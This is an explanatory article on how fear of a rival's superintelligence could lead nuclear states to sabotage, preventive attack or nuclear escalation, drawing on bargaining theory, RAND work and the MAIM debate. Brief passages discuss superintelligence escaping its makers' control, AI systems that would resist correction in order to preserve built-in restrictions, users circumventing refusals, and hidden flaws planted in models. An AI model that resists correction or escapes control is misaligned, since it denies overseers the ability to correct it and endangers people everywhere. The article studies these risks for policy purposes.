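# The risk that fear of a rival's superintelligence leads to nuclear war

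## The fear of disempowerment and the nuclear setting

Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided all-out war with one another, largely because each expects unbearable damage in return. Some analysts now think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end this mutual deterrence, and that a government that expected this might go to war before it happened.

In the scenario of concern, one nuclear power sees another close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every strategically important field. Its leaders expect to be at the rival's mercy once the system works. Their missiles and submarines can still destroy the rival, but they doubt that this will be true in five years. They can accept the coming weakness, try to negotiate, sabotage the rival's AI programme or attack it. Sabotage or attack could start a conflict that ends in nuclear use, even if nobody wanted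 that at the start.

Such leaders fear disempowerment, which means the loss of a state's independence or of its government's hold on power, whether to a rival state or to an AI nobody controls. Rulers might fall even if their country keeps its borders, and some would think that no better than conquest.

None of this requires superintelligence to exist, and it does not exist yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as a possible successor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive tasks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and they note that the estimated dates have since moved much closer. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because evidence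 for it is lacking. That attitude makes war less likely while it lasts, but it might not last long if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

### How a small lead could grow

A nuclear power that falls a few months behind in a technology is not normally at its rivals' mercy. The argument that AI is different rests mostly on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, until some limit stopped the process.

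*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, gives a numerical example. If a laboratory built an AI that did world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and then made 10,000 copies of it, their effort would equal that of a million researchers. Not all of that effort would have to turn into progress, because even a tenfold overall speed-up, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, a laboratory that automated its research six months before a rival would have done five years of work at the old speed by the time the rival's automated researchers started.

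A lead of that kind might become a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Including nuclear-armed rivals sets a high bar. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue adversaries but their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the deterrents fail as well. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power and water systems would give its owner only subnuclear dominance, because a nuclear-armed victim would be frightened but could still retaliate.

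There are good reasons to doubt that a state could gain a runaway lead, and some come from people who take the danger of war seriously. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, other states would have time to notice and build their own systems, or copy what they needed. They could also steal the technology instead of using force, since even the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. Others point out that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before it changes a military balance.

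These objections make it less likely that a small lead becomes decisive, but they don't eliminate the fear. Rivals can keep pace with a project that leaks. If a project is secure enough to keep its lead, they lose that peaceful way of catching up, and Katzke and Futerman think military intervention then becomes a serious possibility.

### A rival that keeps control and a rival that loses it

A government that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can hope that its rival's weapon will fail. With superintelligence, some failures would be worse than success. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival with a powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether it keeps firm control of the AI or loses control of it.

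Loss of control means that the builders can no longer constrain what the system does. The worry begins with training, which, as Rendall and colleagues explain, rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants but leaves it largely unknown why the system does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A superintelligence with goals that its makers never intended might harm people as a by-product, for example by taking resources they need, and people in other countries would be just as exposed.

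The two fears also tend to rise together, because a leader who believes that superintelligence could overwhelm the militaries of the great powers has most of the grounds for fearing loss of control as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone with this belief must also believe that losing control of superintelligence would be catastrophic. They add that the speed of progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop methods of control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

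Concern for its own safety may not stop the builder. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as a loss of control. A state that cares above all about its own survival will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. A third country also bears the 10% risk but has no say in the decision.

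A state with superior AI would struggle to reassure a rival that fears both conquest and an AI that escapes its makers. A promise not to exploit the AI, even if the rival believed it, would not address the fear of escape. Proof that the AI was perfectly obedient would address it, but would also increase the fear of conquest, since a would-be conqueror needs an obedient superintelligence.

### What nuclear weapons protect, and for how long

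Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear attack by either side would cause the attacker's own destruction. This depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. States get this capability by making some of their weapons hard to find or reach, for instance by putting them on submarines or mobile land-based launchers. The threat of retaliation can deter an attack even if the retaliation would not be large enough to win a war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

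The United States and the Soviet Union put this logic into a joint statement in 1990, which aimed to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike by favouring "highly survivable systems". Chinese strategists have a similar concept, "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on mutual vulnerability between powers. Superintelligence threatens this stability if it lets its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, known as a successful counterforce strike, or shoot down whatever survives. Analysts disagree about whether any AI could do this, but a state that expected a rival's AI to succeed would see its own best protection as temporary.

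That expectation motivates a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a future shift in power. A preemptive attack answers an assault believed to be imminent. Bombing a rival's data centres while its AI is still in training would be preventive, because the AI does not yet threaten anyone and its owner may have no plan to use it against anyone. Katzke and Futerman, like many others, call such attacks "preemptive". The distinction matters, though, because a government considering preventive war usually has time to think and reason to wonder whether the danger is real, while one considering a preemptive attack may have only minutes.

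Fear of disempowerment could lead a state to attack a rival's AI programme. Even leaders who had held back from doing so might strike first in a later crisis if they came to believe the rival was about to use its new capabilities to disarm them. Rendall and colleagues observe that worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the worries were unjustified.

### Who has the weapons and who has the AI

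Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the annual summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Russia and the United States own most of them. The figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The stockpile is the warheads the military could use, and the total adds retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column follows Rendall and colleagues, who name the United States and China as the countries at the forefront of AI.

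| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory | At the AI frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | No |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Yes |

All of these are estimates, and they have become harder to make since New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia had declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In March the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 more than Kristensen and Korda do, but an error of that size makes little difference to deterrence.

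Nobody can draw up a comparable table for AI. Planes and missiles are relatively easy to count, whereas Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same laboratories and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. Outsiders can watch data centres, power use and chip supplies, which is why Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a nearly finished superintelligence from China. It would be harder for outsiders to judge how much a state could do with what it had built.

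The United States has a large nuclear arsenal as well as the AI. Katzke and Futerman think it and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence, because this would require AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories on a scale few states have. They think China may also be able to compete. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the two-sided race that much of this literature assumes may still be partly an American idea.

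China's nuclear position is weaker than America's but changing fast. SIPRI reports that China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but that even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. An attacker trying to disarm China would have far fewer weapons to find than one trying to disarm Russia. China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, separate from their launchers, and in November 2025 it reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But it has begun to put a few warheads on operational forces while it develops an early-warning system, which Kristensen and Korda read as an effort to strengthen its second strike.

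Most discussion of this risk concerns the United States and China, but Russia may face a starker choice because it has nuclear weapons and lacks comparable AI. Katzke and Futerman note that a state which thinks it has a fair chance of winning the race has a reason not to risk an attack. China may have that reason, but Russia hardly does. If Russian leaders came to believe that superintelligence would cancel their deterrent, they could try to steal the technology or seek protection from whoever owned it. Otherwise, they would have a limited time in which to use the world's largest nuclear arsenal before it lost its value. Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, which Katzke and Futerman mention as one form that an attack on an American project might take. Russian leaders may or may not think about AI in these terms.

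The other six nuclear states hold about 1,100 warheads between them. Those that do not expect an ally at the frontier of AI to protect them could face a smaller version of Russia's problem.

### AI that launches weapons is a different danger

In the danger described here, human leaders decide to fight because of what AI may do to the balance of power. This could happen even if no nuclear command system used AI. Public discussion of AI and nuclear war often focuses on different dangers, such as an AI that fires missiles on its own authority or a warning system that mistakes something harmless for an attack.

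Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, where analysts assume that it mainly does support work such as predictive maintenance and has no launch authority. But Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. They also suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fear of disempowerment could therefore lead a government to hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines.

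### How the question arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and his book remains a standard reference for the claim that fear of such a lead could bring preventive war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" and wanted the United States and its allies to build it first. Katzke and Futerman, in a paper dated December 2024 that circulated from January 2025, used the same premise to argue against a race, since if it were true, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of attack could be a source of stability.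 They claimed that states will deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other gaining a decisive advantage.

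## Theory: when a state that expects to lose power chooses war

War destroys lives, cities and money that both sides would rather keep. The two governments could in principle avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would end with. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that understand how destructive war is still fail to strike such a bargain. Much of the work on preventive attacks against AI programmes builds on his answers.

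A simple example shows why a bargain should exist. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The weaker state would win a war with probability 0.40, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.10 from fighting. War is then worth 0.30 to the weaker state and 0.50 to the stronger one. Any deal that gives the weaker state between 0.30 and 0.50, and its rival the rest, is better for both than fighting. The range of such deals is as wide as the two states' losses combined, so by this reasoning more destructive weapons should make a bargain easier to find, and nuclear powers should have more room for agreement than any earlier states.

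### Why bargains fail

Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that governments have private information about their own strength and determination, and reason to exaggerate both. A state that would fight can look just like one that is bluffing, so its rival may offer too little to prevent war.

Another possible cause of war is that some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Fearon doubted that this causes many wars, because the side that gets the stake can usually compensate the other.

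The most important reason here is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, because no court can hold a great power to a treaty. If both governments can see that the balance is about to shift, the declining one will expect its rival to reopen any deal later and demand more. It may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance, even if neither side has misunderstood anything.

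In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out when a state that expects to lose power chooses war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat his model as the standard example of bargaining that fails even though both states have complete information. A rising state that wants peace can offer concessions, but it can hand over only what it controls now. Any promise of later concessions depends on its goodwill once it is stronger. If the declining state stands to lose more than its rival can hand over at once, no peaceful offer is good enough. For this to happen, the shift in power must be large enough that the declining state has much to lose, and fast enough that the rising state can't make up for the loss with concessions over time.

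Powell also argued that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots for it, with odds that matched their chances in a war, if each trusted the other to accept losing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real country's position. The weaker state from the arithmetic above now faces a rival that will soon have superintelligence. Everything the state values from now on adds up to 1. The period before the rival's AI matures accounts for only 0.10 of that, because the shift is coming soon. Afterwards the state will be able to secure only 0.02 of the remaining 0.90.

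If it fights today, it wins with probability 0.40 and pays a cost of 0.10, so war is worth 0.30. The most that its rival can offer for peace is everything in the present period. The best peace is therefore worth

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118.

War is better by 0.182. But fighting a nuclear power also brings some chance of nuclear ruin, which counts as a loss of 1 in this example. The state fights if it estimates that chance to be below about 18%.

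Both states would be better off if the weaker one kept 0.35 permanently. The rival might sincerely offer this, but both governments know that it could take the offer back once its AI worked.

Now suppose the state is only 50% sure that the shift will happen, and expects to secure 0.30 if there is no shift. On average, it expects 0.16 of the remaining value. The best peace rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244, and the state will accept no more than about a 6% chance of ruin. The table adds three variations.

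| Situation | Value of the best peace | Highest chance of nuclear ruin at which the state fights |
|---|---|---|
| Certain shift, 0.02 secured afterwards | 0.118 | 18% |
| 50% chance of the shift, 0.30 secured if it does not happen | 0.244 | 6% |
| Certain shift, but the present period is worth 0.25 | 0.265 | 3.5% |
| Certain shift, but 0.20 secured afterwards | 0.280 | 2% |
| No shift, 0.30 secured | 0.370 | It never fights |

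A slower or smaller shift makes war much less attractive, as Powell's result implies. So does doubt that the shift will happen. If the state gives it less than about a 28% chance, it prefers peace even to a war with no nuclear risk. Leaders who thought nuclear ruin five times as bad as the example assumes would fight in the first case only if they put the chance of ruin below about 4%.

The example's most important omission is limited sabotage. A state that could delay its rival's AI with a cyberattack might never need to choose between submission and all-out war. This option makes a deliberate decision for full-scale war less likely than one would conclude from the numbers, but it makes some kind of attack more likely, because sabotage seems to carry little risk. The example also assumes that winning ends the threat permanently, but the rival could rebuild bombed laboratories, and its researchers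 would remember what they had learned. An attack that delayed the rival by only a year or two would be worth much less than 0.30.

Other omissions affect the value of peace. The state might steal the technology or find a protector, and either would leave it with more than 0.02. But its rival might lose control of the AI, which would make waiting more dangerous. Some of these dangers threaten both sides, and shared risks could create conditions for cooperation in the game models of *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026).

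### What rapid AI progress changes

Rapid AI progress could cause war in two ways that call for different remedies. One is fundamental instability, where there is no peaceful arrangement that every nuclear power would rationally keep to. The first row of the table is an example. The other is failure to navigate to peace, where an acceptable arrangement exists but governments do not find it in time, or do not understand their situation well enough to look for it.

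Fundamental instability comes mainly from the commitment problem. States keep many of their promises today because they expect to deal with each other again and could be punished for cheating. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear punishment. Its rivals can foresee this and may decide to fight before it gains that advantage. The leading state might also attack. If new weapons strongly favoured the attacker, it would have reason to stop even a much weaker rival from developing them.

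Faster progress also makes private information more valuable and more plentiful. A government with a secret technological advantage can't easily prove it with a small demonstration, because its rival would then start working on a defence. The rival may miss a real advantage and refuse to back down, or imagine one that doesn't exist and attack out of fear.

Leaders might fail to reach a peaceful outcome because of ordinary human limits. They would face technologies they barely understood, with no similar episode to learn from and little time to think. Some might wrongly conclude that the first row of the table described their situation. Out of national pride, they could also reject compromises that would leave the people of both countries better off, such as giving some sovereignty to an international body.

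This second danger is probably easier to reduce. Governments could study the strategic situation before a crisis and work out agreements to share the power that AI brings as well as the wealth. Many leaders want power for its own sake and might not accept money instead. Efforts to change people's minds often disappoint, but these would have to reach only a small number of decision-makers.

Specialists disagree about which of Fearon's causes matters most. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because rivals would come to share expectations. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself dangerous because it rewards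 cutting corners on safety and security.

Kreps's proposal makes sense if the problem is mainly private information, but it could backfire if the problem is commitment. Perfect transparency about a large, imminent shift in power would only confirm to the declining state that it had reason to fight, and a faster race would leave the rising state less time to make concessions that could avert war.

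Fearon doubts that AI would shift power as much as the theory requires. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. An intense conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a state usually cares more about its own survival than anyone else does.

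Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that faced a superintelligent rival could keep far more than 0.02, at least on matters it considered vital. In the worked example, a state that expected to keep more than about 0.22 after the shift would not fight.

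Fearon accepts that an auction in nuclear risk can still end in nuclear war, and he thinks this becomes more likely the more intensely both sides care about what is at issue. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first than about a leader who calmly plans a disarming strike.

His argument also won't restrain leaders who don't believe it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI is or what it will do. The probability of the shift in the worked example is likewise the state's own estimate.

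### The RAND framework for preventive attack

RAND, an American research organisation, has made the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies the variables that push states towards preventive war, examines three scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI sets out the four variables from another version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

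The first variable is how large, fast and lasting leaders expect the shift in power to be. They have most reason to attack if they think AGI will cause explosive economic growth and give its owner decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country's lead to last. Size and speed are Powell's conditions. Durability also matters because a state that expects to catch up in a few years can wait.

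The second variable is how effective the available attacks would be. Mueller lists many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. This variety gives an attacker options and makes complete protection expensive, but it also means that wrecking one kind of target may not stop the programme. An attacker would have to believe that the damage would prevent its own decline, and a short delay might not be enough.

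The framework also covers the harm that each kind of attack could bring on the attacker. Mueller thinks that the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals discourage large strikes on either country's AI industry. He is equally sure that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, although nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has even less reason to fear retaliation. This lower risk of retaliation favours sabotage over open war.

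Finally, leaders have much stronger grounds for fighting now if they expect war sooner or later, or expect their rival to make intolerable demands. A country has little reason to fear a shift in power that favours a friendly state. France, for example, would presumably worry less about an American superintelligence than China would.

This helps explain why the RAND researchers judge war unlikely. To start a preventive war, a state must expect a large shift in power that will leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and must also believe that force is a worthwhile way to prevent its decline. The second belief is hard to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons and a large, dispersed AI industry. States have launched preventive attacks before, but it is riskier to attack a rival that can destroy the attacker's cities.

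Mueller adds reasons why China might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, planning to copy the results and put the technology to better use. In that case they would want spies in American laboratories, and would lose out if an attack destroyed what the spies were looking for. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

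Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the country that was ahead, contrary to the usual scenario. One plausible reason is that a state with working AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state that was merely falling behind would have to guess. The leader might also expect its AI to let it attack with fewer losses. In Powell's terms, it would still be a state that expected to lose power, because a rival's AGI would end its advantage.

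Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. Import AI points out that people who try to convince governments that AI will be immensely powerful may be strengthening the beliefs that make an attack more attractive. This suggests that anyone who warns of a decisive advantage should also explain the doubts about it. Keeping governments uninformed would be a poor alternative, since they would then be more likely to blunder in a crisis.

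Published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's RAND work at the low end and the work of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

### Restraint as a remedy

In the worked example, a state's decision to attack depends on its chance of success, the cost of the attack and the value of peace. Mueller's ways of averting an attack affect the same quantities. A country can protect its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that peace will be tolerable.

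Patell and Guest explore the last of these, which they call restraint, a policy of showing rivals that one would not use superior AI to threaten their survival. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, since even a war that the United States would probably win against a near-equal would harm it severely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

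Even a modest reassurance of American restraint could keep a worried rival from choosing war. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states' independence. If the rival gives each of these claims a probability of one half, assuming the previous ones are true, it puts the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. That is well below the 28% at which war becomes the better choice in the worked example. The rival might also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance would have to last only until the rival caught up.

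#### Costly signals

Talk alone is weak evidence of good intentions because an aggressive government would say the same things as a peaceful one. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that put the sender at some disadvantage. Patell and Guest consider four kinds and model how each would work if the United States were certain to gain a decisive advantage.

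| Signal | When the United States pays | Example of this kind of cost | Can it prevent war in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | No |
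| Reducible cost | Now, with the money back if it keeps its promise | Assets placed with a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth at least as much as the gain from domination |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint in this particular setting because an aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. If it avoids one, it can dominate everyone once its AI is ready. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept, so the rival cannot use that cost to tell an aggressive government from a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

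Tying hands can work because it changes what the United States would later want to do. In the model, an aggressive government gains an amount *V* from using its advantage, but suffers a penalty *m* if it does so after promising not to. It keeps the promise if *m* is at least as large as *V*. The rival still can't tell a restrained government from an aggressive one, since both make the promise, but it has no reason to attack because neither would gain by breaking it.

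A penalty that large is much harder to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they thought it benefited them. Other countries usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care how they treated it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. American behaviour today may be a poor guide to how the country would act when nobody could resist it, and a sum of money that seems huge now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

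They describe a separate type-shift problem, which concerns changes in the government itself. A restrained president may leave office, or may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In their model the rival avoids war only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* is the rival's cost of fighting now and *V*<sub>B</sub> is its loss if the United States later dominates it. If domination would be five times as bad as an early war, the rival attacks once it thinks the chance of such a change is above 20%. It may do so even if it fully trusts the present government, and the signals that this government sends can't settle the matter.

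#### Foreclosure guarantees

The most direct solution would be for the United States to make itself unable to exploit a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. American AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or they might have these abilities but refuse to use them against another country's independence, even on government orders. A rival that was certain of this would have nothing to fear from American intentions, so shifts in the balance of power or changes of government would no longer matter.

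Present technology cannot provide such certainty. Developers do not know how to make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and users regularly find ways around built-in refusals. Verification would be harder still. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no others existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. The Americans would be reluctant to allow inspections that revealed how their best systems worked.

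Restricting the AI alone would not be enough either, because an apparently harmless system could help invent technologies that the military then used without it. AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the restrictions on to the next. A system that preserved its restrictions in this way might resist correction by its makers, who regard the ability to correct it as an important safeguard against accidents. The guarantee could therefore increase everyone's risk of losing control of AI, even as it reduced a rival's fear of conquest.

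#### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose several near-term measures, none of which they consider sufficient alone. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write respect for sovereignty into the published documents that define how AI systems should behave. Regular diplomacy would let it renew its assurances and find out whether rivals believed them. This would help a little with the type-shift problem, because rivals would see fresh evidence after each change of government.

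Congress could also take more control over decisions to attack, but much would depend on how the law defined a conflict. One earlier war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A strike by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so it might fall outside that definition.

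Some reassurances could alarm the countries they were meant to calm. For example, those countries might read new rules for secret weapons derived from AI as evidence that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Patell and Guest also discuss more radical ideas. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone, although an aggressor with superior AI might try to recover them by force as it attacked. Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could deceive the sensors and that the United States had no other weapons capable of a first strike.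 A third mechanism would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

They conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Restraint looks more practical if the rival is uncertain, as it would be in most realistic cases. Other analysts would combine reassurance with preparation in case it fails. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr 2026) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes a strategy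 that relies less on promises. It would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare the United States to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reached AGI first.

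## Escalation analysis: the steps from sabotage to nuclear use

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could take steps well short of war, such as corrupting a training run or cutting the power to a data centre, and perhaps nobody would ever prove who did it. The nuclear danger is that the conflict might escalate if the attack failed or the victim retaliated. Most of the writing on this risk concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

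### What MAIM claims

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. They predict that if one state races towards a strategic monopoly, other great powers will disable its AI project before it is finished. They consider this feasible because the largest AI projects depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. In their view, a government that understood this would be deterred from seeking dominance, and they think the AI superpowers already deter each other in this way.

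They also recommend that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage, and make this vulnerability less dangerous by telling each other what would provoke an attack and agreeing on an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile actions by severity. Their own ladder starts with espionage and goes through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

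MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would attack while a rival's AI was still in development. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Nuclear deterrence has worked as long as nobody attacks, but states might have to carry out a few real MAIM attacks before anyone believed the threat.

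The most detailed account of how such attacks could escalate is in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delaney reduces the prediction to three claims: China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, it will attack the American programme to prevent this, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He estimates about a one-in-four chance that all three hold. He makes China the attacker for simplicity, but the same reasoning could apply to Russia.

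### Going up the ladder

Delaney lists six kinds of attack in ascending order of severity and expects China to be far less willing to use the later ones. He counts attacks as effective if they delay American AI development by at least six months.

The first step is **cyberattacks** on training runs and data centres. The attacker hopes to gain time with little effort, and might not need to destroy anything. If Chinese hackers planted hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might no longer trust the model with military work. Delaney points out that a decisive advantage depends on such work. States hack each other constantly, so the victim would probably repair the damage, tighten security and respond in kind. The conflict could stop there if the delay gave the two governments enough time to negotiate. The danger is that the threshold for nuclear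 retaliation is uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

**Covert sabotage** does physical damage without an open attack. An attacker might hire local criminals to damage a data centre or its external connections, hoping to cause more lasting harm than hackers could while still denying responsibility. Denial can help both sides, because a government that has not publicly blamed anyone is under less pressure to retaliate. But hired criminals can get caught, and an explosion that killed workers would make the sabotage much harder to keep quiet. The victim could then expose the plot, expel diplomats, or sabotage the attacker's own data centres.

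Secrecy also makes sabotage a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage itself deters rivals. They also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. But a laboratory that suffers an unexplained power failure cannot tell whose line it crossed or what it would have to do to prevent the next attack. The attacker could claim responsibility privately, but it would then lose much of the protection of secrecy.

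Delaney's next step is the repeated **assassination** of leading AI researchers, meant to remove rare expertise and frighten others out of the field. This seems a bad way to gain six months, since many people know how to build frontier AI and the survivors would have a new reason to finish the work. It would also turn a dispute over computers into one over murdered citizens. The targeted state could kill the attacker's scientists in return, and fear of this might hold the attacker back. The targeted state might also move its researchers into a few guarded sites, which would make its programme easier to destroy with missiles.

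**Conventional missile strikes** on data centres and the power grid would be open war. The attacker would hope to destroy years of construction within an hour, and to keep the war limited by using no nuclear weapons and hitting only targets related to AI. Delaney doubts that the victim would see the strikes as limited, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces. An American president would face overwhelming pressure to strike back at Chinese territory. The two sides would then have to agree to stop fighting when they trusted each other least. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, which is the best reason to think that China would stop before launching such strikes.

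**Tactical nuclear strikes** on AI infrastructure would use smaller nuclear weapons built for limited use in battle. The attacker would hope to destroy targets that ordinary explosives could not reach and shock the victim into giving up. But a nuclear weapon aimed at the American interior would have to travel a long way, and radar could not show how powerful its warhead was. Even if the United States waited for the explosion before responding, it might launch its own nuclear strike to keep anyone from concluding that such attacks work. After that, the two governments could rely only on each other's self-control to stop the escalation.

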